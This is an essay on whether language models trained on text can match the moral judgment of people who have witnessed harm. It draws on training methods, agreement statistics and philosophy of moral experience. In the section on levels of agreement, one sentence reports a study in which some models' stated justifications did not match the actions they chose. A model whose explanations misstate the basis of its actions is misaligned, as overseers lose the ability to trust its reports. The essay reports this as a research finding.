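# Can moral judgment learned from text match moral judgment formed through experience?

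## What does it mean for two moral judgments to match?

People now bring moral questions to large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. They ask whether to stop a dying parent's treatment, whether to report a colleague, or who should get a scarce organ. Almost everything these programs learn about injury, cruelty or grief comes from what people have written. Doctors, judges, medics and aid workers have read about harm too, but they have also faced it in person and had to act. Whether learning from text and learning from experience lead to the same moral judgments is partly a philosophical question about what experience teaches. It is also an empirical question, which researchers study by giving models and people the same cases.

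Whether moral judgment learned from text can match judgment formed through experience depends on what counts as the same judgment. Suppose an 84-year-old man with pneumonia refuses to go into hospital, and his daughter asks the doctor to admit him anyway. The doctor and a language model both answer that the refusal should stand. They agree on the verdict, but the doctor may have noticed something the model missed, or have had different reasons, or do something else once she is in the room and the daughter is crying.

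### How a language model learns about harm

Companies train a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest, the model receives an enormous body of text and has to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

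log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

A model that has to predict how a coroner's report continues, or what a nurse wrote on a forum after a bad night, will do better if it has learned what people count as harm and which harms they consider worse, even though nobody teaches it ethics at this stage.

A pretrained model is fluent but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller, curated set of questions and good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as shaping how the model responds more than adding new ability. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes scores from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences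 between pairs of answers, from scores produced by a rule that checks the output against a reference answer. Such a rule works for arithmetic, but a hard moral case has no agreed reference answer, so its score has to come from somebody's preferences or from written principles.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on written principles. Its January 2026 post *Claude's new constitution* describes a long document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses. These stages produce a text-trained model, meaning one whose knowledge of harm comes from written descriptions and is later adjusted by human ratings and other training.

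The phrase "learned from text" is a simplification, because current models learn from more than text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, although part of the audio and video reached the model as transcripts or captions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists text and more than a billion images, but no audio or video. European law requires the companies to publish these summaries, but they contain little detail. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives both a D+ for usefulness. Neither company says how many of the images show an injury or a death, so outsiders cannot tell how much the models have learned from pictures of harm.

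People's experience also enters through the ratings. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages crowd workers to choose between responses and to test the models for safety. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals who created examples of real knowledge work. If some of these people are nurses or lawyers, some of what they have learned on the job reaches the model as a choice between two answers or a written example. Reinforcement learning loosely resembles learning on the job because it works by trial and error, but the model receives only a number as feedback, and no patient gets worse because of a bad training answer.

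### Witnessing and practice

"Experience" is ambiguous too. In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath (2025) separates two senses of the word. Résumé experience is experience at doing something, such as ten years of nursing or six years as a judge. People can have more or less of it, and employers care about it because doing a thing repeatedly tends to make people better at it, though McGrath adds that not all practice improves judgment. An impression is a mental state that presents the world as being a certain way. People undergo impressions passively, and impressions directly justify beliefs. For example, someone who sees a red tomato needs no further argument that it is red.

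Practice is time spent making a kind of decision and living with the results, and witnessing is being present at a particular event or undergoing it. Witnessing only roughly matches what McGrath calls impressions. She follows the philosopher Michael Hinton, who counted the events a person has witnessed and the activities they have taken part in as experience in an ordinary biographical sense. She uses "impression" only for the mental state. A person who watches a beating has impressions of it, and so does a person who hallucinates one without having witnessed any beating.

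A person can have practice without having witnessed what they judge, or witness something without having any practice. McGrath's example is the particle physicist, who has years of experience at physics but has never had an impression of a particle. Similarly, an appeal judge can spend decades deciding cases about violence from written records and never see one person hit another. A passer-by who pulls a child out of a burning car has witnessed harm but has no practice in dealing with it. Practitioners, the people whose work has brought them face to face with the harm they judge, usually have both, so it is hard to tell which has shaped their judgment. A text-trained model has witnessed nothing, and reinforcement learning gives it at most a thin analogue of practice.

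### Five levels of agreement

Most studies compare verdicts, because verdicts are easy to count. But it can be hard to establish what a model's verdict is. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. May and his co-authors point to a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. A study that uses only one format may therefore find agreement that would disappear in the other.

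Practitioners also disagree among themselves, so a model can be compared with the spread of verdicts across a group. Suppose 100 doctors read the pneumonia case, and 70 would respect the man's refusal while 30 would admit him. A model that answers "respect it" on every run agrees with the majority but doesn't reflect the disagreement. A model that gives that answer on about 70 runs in 100 reproduces the spread. The comparison has to be made case by case, because a model could match the doctors' overall split across a set of cases while being divided on different cases than they are.

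Before judging a situation, a person has to notice which of its features matter, an ability called moral sensitivity. At the bedside, the doctor might notice that the old man cannot say what day it is, or that his daughter answers every question for him. Most studies rely on vignettes, short written cases that remove much of this work because their writers have already decided which facts to include. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise research on models for relying too heavily on prepackaged scenarios whose moral features are explicitly highlighted, and for seldom testing properly whether a model recognises that it needs more information. In the pneumonia case, for example, a careful reader would ask whether the man is confused before giving a verdict.

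Two moral judgments can also be compared by the reasons behind them. Kilov and colleagues divide this part of moral judgment into weighing the features, attaching moral reasons to them and combining these into a coherent judgment. One doctor might respect the refusal because the man's life is his own, and another because the ward is full. They reach the same verdict while the ward is full, but would disagree if a bed came free. May and his co-authors make a corresponding distinction for models between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

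Asking a model to state its reasons does not settle whether it has that competence, because models have absorbed the commentary on well-known moral problems along with the problems. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this worry the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. A better test is to change one detail at a time and see whether the verdict changes. In an example from the UAB Reporter article, lying to a spouse becomes acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A person or model that responds to the relevant reasons should therefore change the verdict because of the party but not because of the weekday.

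The last level is conduct, which is what the judge does when the case is real. People fail to act on their own verdicts because they are tired or frightened, or because someone is pleading with them. Sometimes they are right to depart from a verdict, having seen what carrying it out would mean. For a model, conduct means the actions it takes with tools, such as sending a message or altering a record. What a model says does not reliably indicate what it will do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) covers 13 models, and in some of them the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

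Two judgments that agree on one level may still differ on the others. Even agreement on all five would not make a judgment correct, because practitioners can share a mistake, and a model that matched them perfectly would share it too.

### Measuring agreement: kappa

The raw percentage of cases on which two judges agree overstates how well their judgments match when both give the same answer most of the time. For example, two hypothetical judges might rule on the same 100 cases, agree on 90, and each answer "permissible" 90 times.

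| | Judge B: permissible | Judge B: not permissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: permissible | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A: not permissible | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Had both judges scattered their answers at random in these proportions, they would both have said "permissible" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the cases and both "not permissible" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance alone therefore yields agreement of 0.82. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this amount and divides by the room that was left above it:

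kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means that the judges agree less often than they would by chance. For the pair in the table, 0.44 is a better description than 90 percent, because Judge B agreed on only five of the ten cases that Judge A found impermissible.

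Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction, coming out low even when raters agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) gives a real set of yes-or-no ratings in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88 percent. Because 52 of those 53 agreements were a "yes", kappa was only 0.18. Rearranging the agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the total unchanged, raised kappa to 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), the effect appears whenever one outcome is very common or one rater strongly favours one answer. Moral vignettes can produce the same effect, since a set of mostly easy cases will have one dominant answer.

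For this reason, kappas from different sets of cases are not directly comparable, and it helps to know the raw agreement as well. The most informative comparison is with how well practitioners agree with one another on the same cases. If two doctors have a kappa of only 0.4 with each other, a model that reaches 0.4 with each of them agrees with either one about as well as a colleague would.

### Three ways to run the comparison

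In a same-vignette study, people with and without the relevant experience read the same text and judge the case it describes. Since they all have the same facts, any difference in their verdicts must come from what they brought with them, but that need not be experience. Doctors, for example, differ from other people in schooling, income and age, and perhaps already differed in temperament when they chose medicine.

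A witness-versus-reader study compares someone who was present at an event with someone who has read an account of it. If the two disagree about the old man with pneumonia, the account may have left out that he was confused, and one more sentence would have fixed the omission. Or the witness may have learned something from being in the room that no sentence could convey. To tell which, researchers would have to give the reader everything the witness can put into words and see whether the two still disagree.

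A judgment-versus-conduct study compares what people or models say they would do with what they actually do. Evidence of conduct can come from hospital files or court records for practitioners, and from tasks in which they can act for models. Real cases rarely match the written ones in every detail, so some of the difference between stated judgment and conduct may be due to differences between the cases.

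Most comparisons of models with practitioners use the same-vignette design, with the model in the place of the inexperienced reader. This design is convenient because researchers can give one text to a panel of doctors and run it through a model a thousand times, whereas a language model cannot stand at a bedside. It also suits the field's evaluations, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize in *Beyond Verdicts* for concentrating on whether models can match human judgments.

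Such a study tests the experience a practitioner brings to a text, not the effect of witnessing the events it describes. A doctor who reads about the old man may well draw on memories of patients she has sat with, but neither she nor the model has met this man. Similarly, McGrath observes that what philosophers call judgments about cases are usually judgments about types of case, such as whether a surgeon may ever kill one healthy patient to save five. But someone who sees a parent strike a child in a car park and thinks "that was cruel" is judging one particular event.

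A high kappa in a same-vignette study therefore has two possible explanations. The written record may contain what doctors learn from practice. Or picking out the facts that matter may be the part that takes practice, and whoever wrote the vignette has already done it, leaving a problem that both the doctor and the model can solve.

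## What can witnessing harm teach that a description cannot?

Philosophers have relied mostly on examples to work out what witnessing adds to a description. A useful one is Orwell's *A Hanging* (1931), which describes the execution of a Hindu prisoner in colonial Burma, where Orwell had served as a policeman. Warders grip the man by the arm and shoulder as he walks the forty yards to the gallows, and the narrator follows, watching his bare back. The prisoner steps slightly aside to avoid a puddle.

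Until that moment, the narrator writes, he "had never realized what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man". With two minutes to live, the prisoner was still keeping his feet dry. His nails were growing, he was planning ahead, and he saw the same gravel and walls as the men who were about to kill him. The narrator says he saw the "unspeakable wrongness" of cutting such a life short.

A policeman would have known all of this the night before, except for the puddle. He knew that the prisoner was alive, healthy and conscious, and that hanging him would end that. Either he learned something that no list of such facts contains, or he learned nothing new but came to feel what he already knew.

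Orwell may have invented part of the scene, though it can still illustrate what witnessing might do. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes his biographer Bernard Crick, who called the piece "a compound of fact and fiction". It also reports the critic James Wood's suggestion that the puddle, the scene's most persuasive detail, may derive from the novel *War and Peace*, in which a condemned man adjusts his blindfold moments before his execution.

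### Five roles for experience

According to Phillips's (2020) review of *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath distinguishes four ways in which observation contributes to ordinary knowledge and argues that it can contribute to moral knowledge in all the same ways. The experience of the hanging might have done five different things.

| Role | What it would mean in the prison yard |
|---|---|
| Supplying facts | The narrator finds out something about the execution that he did not know. |
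| Giving a concept | He acquires an idea that he could not form before. |
| Training recognition | He becomes better at noticing what matters in scenes like this one. |
| Triggering a judgment | The puddle prompts a conclusion that he could have reached by thinking. |
| Serving as evidence | What he sees counts in favour of a general moral claim, for example that execution is wrong. |

A description can supply facts as well as a visit can if its writer includes the right ones. An official record of the hanging would probably give the time of death and leave out the puddle. A witness picks up details that nobody thought worth writing down, and can look again when something seems odd. A better description, such as Orwell's, removes much of that advantage by including the puddle, the warders' grip and the prisoner's steady cry of "Ram!" from under the hood. Even philosophers who think people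 know the basic moral truths by thought alone can accept that experience supplies facts. In the position McGrath calls "generic rationalism", empirical evidence matters only when people apply those truths to cases.

Concepts are harder to pass on in words. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume argued that all our ideas are faint copies of impressions, which for him included passions such as love and hate. On this view, people can freely combine ideas, as when they imagine a golden mountain, but they cannot create the basic ideas they combine, so a blind man has no notion of colours. Hume thought something similar holds, to a lesser degree, for the passions, so a man of mild manners "can form no idea of inveterate revenge or cruelty".

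Taken literally, Hume's rule gives the witness no advantage over the reader. The mild man has never felt cruelty, and watching a hanging would not make him feel it. Hume also allowed an exception. He thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one would notice the gap in a graded row and could imagine the missing shade. He considered the case too unusual to overturn his general rule. But a reader who has been frightened, hurt and helpless may be able to imagine a condemned man's terror in much the same way, because a good description can show which familiar feelings that terror lies between.

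As far as anyone can tell, a text-trained model has no such row of shades to work from. It may still apply the word "cruel" to the right acts. Hume would have been suspicious, because he thought people who often use a term tend to imagine it has a definite idea attached. He tested such terms by asking which impression the supposed idea came from. A model would fail that test, but that matters only if judging harm requires a concept in Hume's sense, and not just the ability to tell cruel acts from others.

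Recognition develops over many cases, so witnessing a single hanging can do little to train it. McGrath describes moral education as training an early reaction that something is "off". She cites research in which children as young as fifteen months show surprise at situations that are somehow normatively odd, and look longer at whatever is wrong. Upbringing then refines the reaction until morally important features draw the child's attention.

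Descriptions can do some of this training. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, points out that speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. He uses this to defend the idea of unconscious moral reasoning, but language models have learned grammar from examples in text, which suggests that they could learn an unstated moral standard in the same way. However, a person or model trained on descriptions learns to recognise harm that a writer has already put into words, while someone standing in the yard has to notice the puddle without anyone pointing it out.

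Witnessing harm does not reliably make people better at recognizing it, either. Francis, the head jailer in Orwell's "A Hanging", has evidently attended many executions. After this one, he tells a story about a condemned man who clung to the bars of his cage until six warders pulled him off, and he remembers the man as troublesome.

### Trigger or evidence?

The moment at the puddle may have either triggered the narrator's judgment that executions are wrong or provided evidence for it. A tiled floor might prompt a student to discover a theorem, but the proof would not mention the tiles. If the puddle worked the same way, a film or an hour of quiet thought could have taken its place. If it was evidence, the narrator had less reason to condemn executions before the walk than after it.

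The narrator needed to see only one hanging to reach his judgment, which supports the trigger view. A researcher who suspects that a drug causes rashes would want to see more patients, but the narrator seems to have seen why the killing was wrong, and that reason applies to any healthy, conscious person, whether or not anyone witnesses the killing.

Imagined cases also seem to work almost as well as real ones. An imaginary drug trial provides no evidence about the drug, but Orwell's essay would arguably lose little of its force if he had made up the puddle. One could reply that a person's considered reaction to an imagined case is itself a kind of evidence, but then witnessing has no special standing. Wodak similarly argues that what people know about thought experiments is easier to explain by intuition than by perception, since nobody has perceived the cases.

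A more metaphysical argument is that wrongness causes nothing, so nobody can observe it. Williamson (2022) answers in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* that none of the main current theories of knowledge requires a causal connection with the thing known.

McGrath uses history to argue against the trigger view. Many people now find it obvious that slavery is unjust, but countless others who understood the claim would have thought it false. Hardly anyone who understood 1 + 1 = 2 has ever thought it false. If thinking alone were enough to recognize this injustice, it would be odd that so many people who thought about slavery got it wrong. Phillips replies that modest claims about reasons are better candidates for self-evidence, such as the claim that an act's causing pain is a reason not to do it. A slaveholder could have accepted that claim and still believed that other considerations outweighed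 the pain.

McGrath also describes how an ordinary observation can bear on a moral belief. Suppose you believe that a practice is seriously wrong, and that a certain friend is too decent to do anything seriously wrong as a habit. If you then discover that she does it regularly, you might reasonably become less sure that the practice is wrong. Phillips finds this persuasive, although he notes that the discovery counts only when combined with what you believe about your friend. Orwell's prison yard contains similar evidence. As the prisoner calls on his god, everyone changes colour and one or two of the bayonets waver. If men who are used to the work can hardly bear it, that is some reason to think the work is wrong, but a reader who trusts Orwell's account has this evidence too.

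The case for witnessing would be stronger if people could see that a particular act is wrong without applying a rule. McGrath argues that they can, using the case of the adult who strikes a child in a car park. The witness's verdict does not feel like the result of reasoning. To deduce it, the witness would need a rule for when an act is wrong, stated in wholly non-moral terms. The witness would have to be relying on this rule and know it as well as they know the verdict. Few people could state such a rule.

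Wodak replies that speakers cannot state many rules of grammar either, and that a useful rule can have exceptions. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, though they know that penguins cannot. They might use "hitting children is wrong" in the same way to judge the car park case. McGrath objects that a claim about most cases of hitting children would have to rest on wrongs people had already observed. Wodak answers that such rules need not be statistical and can describe what is characteristic of a kind of act.

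If Wodak is right, the witness sees the facts and judges them by applying a rule, so a full description would serve equally well. McGrath holds that people sometimes learn that a type of behaviour is wrong by witnessing one instance of it, having previously thought it unobjectionable. On her view, the witness gains moral knowledge directly and can use it as evidence against a rule.

Which account fits the narrator depends on what he thought about hanging beforehand, which Orwell doesn't tell us. If he had never considered it, the trigger view explains the change well enough. If he had considered it carefully and approved, the walk overturned a settled belief, and it is hard to see how it could do so rationally without giving him a new reason. A defender of the trigger view could still say that seeing the prisoner step around the puddle led him to give proper weight to a reason he already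 had. That is the better reading of the essay, since the narrator says he realised what killing a man means and mentions no new fact about killing. But a defender who says this concedes that the narrator had been giving the reason too little weight, and that thinking had not corrected him.

Evidence from a scene can also be one-sided. Orwell never says what the prisoner had done. If the prisoner had killed someone, a person who had seen the murder but not the hanging might have come away with the opposite conviction. The philosopher James Hutton, who defends emotion as a source of moral knowledge, admits that people's emotions are frequently biased or unduly swayed by the situation. The photographs that activists use can correct a judgment that ignored a harm, but they raise the same worry, since each shows one actual instance, leaves out the harms outside its frame, and invites a general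 conclusion. McGrath's *Normative ethics, conversion, and pictures as tools of moral persuasion* (2011) offers a qualified defence of using them.

### Mary and Maria

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour that books can teach but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something. McGrath cites Alex Byrne's suggestion that Mary's visual system gives her information in "visualese" that nobody could have given her in English. Other philosophers think she gains only an ability, such as recognising red on sight, but on either view she gains something she did not get from reading.

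McGrath presents Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Immanuel Kant about his moral philosophy, as a moral counterpart to Mary. Maria had studied Kant closely, and McGrath stipulates that she understood what morality requires and why. Yet she told Kant of "a vast emptiness" inside her and said that nothing attracted her. McGrath suggests that Maria, like Mary in her room, has all the theory but lacks the relevant kind of contact, because she does not experience anything as mattering.

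For Maria, unlike Mary, the relevant "experience" has to include feeling something. Mary needs to leave her room, but Maria could have stood in the prison yard, seen the puddle and taken in every fact without being moved, and then being there would not have helped her.

McGrath bases her account on this point, treating moral experience as perception assisted by feeling. Feeling first draws a person's attention to the features that matter, then helps them move from how the scene looks to a judgment such as "that was cruel". The person need not see the cruelty itself, as Mary sees red, and may only judge that the act was cruel. On this account, Maria's emptiness is also a gap in her knowledge, because she is less likely to notice what matters and less able to classify it when she does.

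McGrath calls moral experience a privileged form of access, just as tasting a pretzel is the privileged way to find out that it is salty, though a person can also see the salt. She accepts that moral experience could mislead people systematically and still be moral experience, and that people can make justified moral judgments while feeling nothing. Her account therefore allows for a judge without feelings who gets the verdicts right, perhaps by relying on what others say. The feeling does not require a live event either, since a character in one of Hutton's examples changes her mind about slavery after reading *Roots*.

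### Acquaintance with suffering

Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, makes a bolder claim, that people who are indifferent to suffering are ignorant of something. He borrows Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance, which consists in direct awareness of a thing and differs from knowing truths about it. People speak this way when they say that they know the pain of losing someone. The argument has four steps:

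1. To suffer is to be directly aware of a particular pain and of a felt aversion to it.
2. Nothing in the way a pain feels marks it as one person's and not another's. Two people who shared part of a brain could have the very same headache, and each would feel it as their own.
3. Anyone directly aware of another person's pain and aversion would therefore be averse to that pain.
4. So anyone who knew another's suffering in this way would feel at least some motivation to relieve it.

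The second step is the most open to doubt. Atiq discusses Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins whose brains are linked by a band of tissue. After a sledging accident, Krista said that she felt her sister's pain but that it did not hurt her. If that is literally true, a person can feel another's pain without sharing the aversion to it. Atiq thinks it more likely that the link carried only part of the feeling, but he is not sure what to make of the case.

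Even if the argument succeeds, witnesses do not have the knowledge it describes. Atiq accepts that probably nobody has ever been directly acquainted with another person's suffering. A surgeon can see the damage that causes a pain but not the pain. The narrator, standing five yards from the gallows, was no more directly acquainted with the prisoner's terror than a reader in London. The nearest substitute is empathic distress, which is the onlooker's own pain and only resembles the sufferer's. A written account can also cause this distress, though it is easier to ignore than a voice crying out a few yards away.

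Acquaintance may also be short-lived. Atiq cites the philosopher Michael Tye, who holds that Mary is acquainted with a shade of red only while she is conscious of it. By that standard, a doctor who thinks back to a death she attended ten years ago is no longer acquainted with anything in it. She has a memory of it, and Hume described memories as faithful copies in faint and dull colours. She may therefore differ only in degree from someone who has read a good account of the death.

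Atiq thinks that how people respond to their distress matters as much as feeling it. They can relieve the other person's suffering while remaining aware of it. But he argues that looking away to escape the distress is like believing whatever is comfortable. He calls the willingness to keep looking a form of intellectual courage.

Orwell's witnesses do badly by this measure. While the prisoner calls out, they all want him killed quickly to stop the noise. Soon after the hanging, they are laughing at Francis's stories and drinking the superintendent's whisky, and the narrator laughs as loudly as anyone. They may still have noticed that something was wrong. The American Conservative quotes another passage in which Orwell writes that everybody concerned with a hanging he had watched knew it to be "a dreadful, unnatural action". But the essay records a change of mind in only one of the people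 in the yard.

At the puddle, the narrator was struck by the loss of a person who could see and plan, "one mind less, one world less", rather than by suffering. The prisoner was walking steadily and showed no obvious pain. A few minutes earlier, when a dog ran up and tried to lick his face, the prisoner had looked on without curiosity. Acquaintance with pain, even if witnesses could have it, would therefore leave out something the narrator learned. This does not refute Atiq, who limits his argument to the duty to relieve suffering.

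### Learning something or becoming someone else

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two effects a new experience can have. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have known without it, as seeing the tomato does for Mary. A personally transformative experience changes what she cares about or who she takes herself to be. Becoming a parent can do both, and so would becoming a vampire, another of Paul's examples. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience cannot work out how good the result would be for her by imagining it, because she does not know what it would be like and her values may change.

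Watching someone die may be an experience of this kind. If so, a medical student cannot fully predict how seeing a patient die for the first time will change her judgments, however much she reads beforehand. But Paul's argument concerns choices about one's own future, and it does not show that the changed person judges better. A change of values can feel just like a discovery, so the narrator's statement that he "realized" something does not show which of the two he experienced. The job has presumably changed Francis too, and few people would call his ease with hangings moral knowledge.

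### Knowing that a harm is wrong and knowing how bad it is

Rationalists, who hold that people know the basic moral principles through reason, have an answer to all these arguments. As *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* puts their case, nobody needs experience of torture to know that torturing an innocent person for fun is wrong, because thinking about what the words mean is enough. Sentimentalists, who base moral knowledge on emotion, reply that people test their principles against particular cases and sometimes have to revise them. That is true of many principles, but it is hard to imagine a case that would count against this one.

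The paper defends sentimentalism as a claim about grasping moral truths rather than knowing them. A person can know that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth, but grasp the difference only when somebody holds up a football and an apple seed. To grasp that a particular act was wrong, the paper argues, is to feel a fitting emotion to the right degree. Most people know that the Holocaust was atrocious, yet many would say that they cannot comprehend how atrocious it was. The paper attributes this to the limits of human emotion, since nobody can feel as much as those events merit.

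The paper contrasts this with the rationalist account of the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that understanding why something is wrong consists of abilities, such as explaining the reasons and judging similar cases. The paper objects that, by this standard, the Holocaust is easy to understand, because anyone who knows what happened in the camps can explain why it was wrong. But the two accounts may describe different achievements. A text-trained model could in principle have the abilities Hills describes, but a model that feels nothing cannot meet the sentimentalist standard.

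The example of the football and the apple seed is better evidence that feeling matters than that witnessing does. Two props can give people a feel for how much bigger the sun is than the earth without their seeing the two side by side, and an essay might do the same for a harm. Witnessing can also give a poor sense of scale. A camp survivor saw a small part of the Holocaust. A historian who was never there may be better able to compare the Holocaust with other atrocities, but less able to say how bad a single day in the camp was. "How bad" can mean either, and descriptions convey the comparison more easily than what the day was like.

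We can judge torture for fun to be wrong without knowing exactly how bad it is, because nothing of any weight counts in its favor. Practitioners often face harder choices. A doctor may have to decide whether to leave a dying man in pain or sedate him so deeply that he cannot say goodbye to his children. She can know by reflection that his pain is a reason to sedate him and that the lost farewell is a reason not to, but she also has to judge how strong each reason is. If witnessing harm teaches something about the strength of these reasons that descriptions leave out, then people who have seen a harm and people who have only read about it should agree in clear cases and disagree more often when two serious harms compete.

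## How much of that can be learned from words?

Books have changed people's minds about harms they never saw. In *Moral Experience*, Hutton uses this fact to work out what a moral experience is. His argument relies on three imaginary people who start with the same view of slavery.

Hutton borrows the example of Fred from the philosopher Richard Werner. Fred is a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total good and harm they do. He knows his theory would permit slavery in the rare circumstances where it did more good than harm, and after careful thought he has accepted this. Then he watches *Roots*, the 1977 television series about slavery, and gives up the theory because slavery now strikes him as obviously wrong. Barney watches the same series and understands what the characters are going through, but he lacks the normal capacity to feel anything in response, and Hutton sees no reason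 to think he would change his mind. Wilma only reads the novel, but she feels the same horror and sorrow as Fred and comes to the same conclusion.

Hutton infers that moral experiences are emotions because the change of mind disappears without the feeling, as with Barney, but remains without the sights and sounds, as with Wilma. He finds the same pattern in Pius, who condemns unmarried couples for living together until he learns that the neighbours he greatly admires are not married. Hutton thinks Pius would relent just as readily if he had never met the couple and had befriended them through letters.

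McGrath rejects the inference. Suppose Alice sees a film of *The Scarlet Letter* and comes to believe that its heroine wears a scarlet letter. Betty forms the same belief by reading the novel, without seeing anything red. By Hutton's reasoning, Betty's case would show that experiences of colour are not visual, which is absurd. People can form beliefs about colour by looking or by reading, so the way Betty formed hers doesn't show what colour experience is. Likewise, the way Wilma formed her belief doesn't show what moral experience is.

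McGrath's objection does not undermine the case for learning moral judgment from text. She accepts that a text message can justify the belief that a friend is wearing his blue shirt, and her argument is consistent with a novel justifying Wilma's belief about slavery. Wilma reached the same verdict as Fred by reading, however moral experience is defined.

Wilma is invented, though, and the argument depends on readers finding her as believable as Fred. Hutton compares her with nineteenth-century Americans who read the narratives of people who had escaped slavery. Fred doesn't see slavery at first hand either. He watches actors in a series based on a novel that Alex Haley published in 1976, more than a century after slavery ended in the United States. Hutton invites doubters to replace Fred with an eighteenth-century utilitarian who sees slavery at first hand. That man might have learned things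 that neither Fred nor Wilma did.

Wilma also brings her own experience to the book. She has presumably been frightened and humiliated, and has loved people she could lose, so the novel only has to remind her of feelings she already knows. A text-trained model seems more like Barney. Hutton cites evidence that people with Barney's condition struggle to make their own moral judgments without rules to apply. But Barney had only his own lack of reaction to go on, while a model's training text probably includes reviews and essays in which readers like Wilma described how the story changed them. The model can learn their conclusions without having the feelings that led to them, much as a person can by asking a friend.

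### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers call this learning from testimony. People rely on it for train times and medical diagnoses, and McGrath reports that most philosophers working on the question think at least some moral knowledge comes from it too.

Even so, something seems to be missing when an adult settles a moral question just by asking. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to realise that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor lacks the abilities that make up understanding on Hills's account, since she can't explain why eating meat is wrong or judge a similar case, such as eating oysters, without asking again.

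Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor does not have those reasons. Defenders of moral testimony, such as Paulina Sliwa, reply that deferring is often the responsible choice, for example when people know their own interests are biasing their judgment.

McGrath points to a different source of unease. If someone calls Julian a fantastic guitarist, we are surprised to learn that she has never heard him play, and if she calls him a fantastic person, we are surprised to learn that she has never met him. We expect people who make passionate judgments like these to have first-hand experience of what they are judging. That may be why it sounds odd when a language model calls a massacre heartbreaking, even though the word is accurate.

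Eleanor's trouble is that her friend gave her a verdict without reasons. If her friend had described what happens in a slaughterhouse, Eleanor could have thought the matter through. Hills distinguishes taking advice in this way from simply deferring. Models receive both kinds of testimony. A crowd worker who prefers one answer to another without saying why gives the model a bare verdict. A survivor's memoir or a philosopher's article also gives reasons. Whether a model gains understanding in Hills's sense depends on whether it can apply those reasons to cases that nobody has written about.

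### What blind people know about appearance

Studying people who lack one of the senses is one way to test how far words can replace experience. The philosopher John Locke doubted that words could replace much of it. He thought a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow and still think yellow was a texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied 20 people blind from birth, along with 20 sighted people in the laboratory and 35 online. In one task, participants sorted 30 animal names into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

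If the blind participants had learned mainly from descriptions, they should have done best on colour, the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a word or two and largely chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but knowing that an animal is a bear isn't enough to infer that it is white.

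These inferences worked well for broad groups but less well for particular animals. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot. Most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55 percent of blind participants said sharks have scales, compared with 20 percent of sighted participants.

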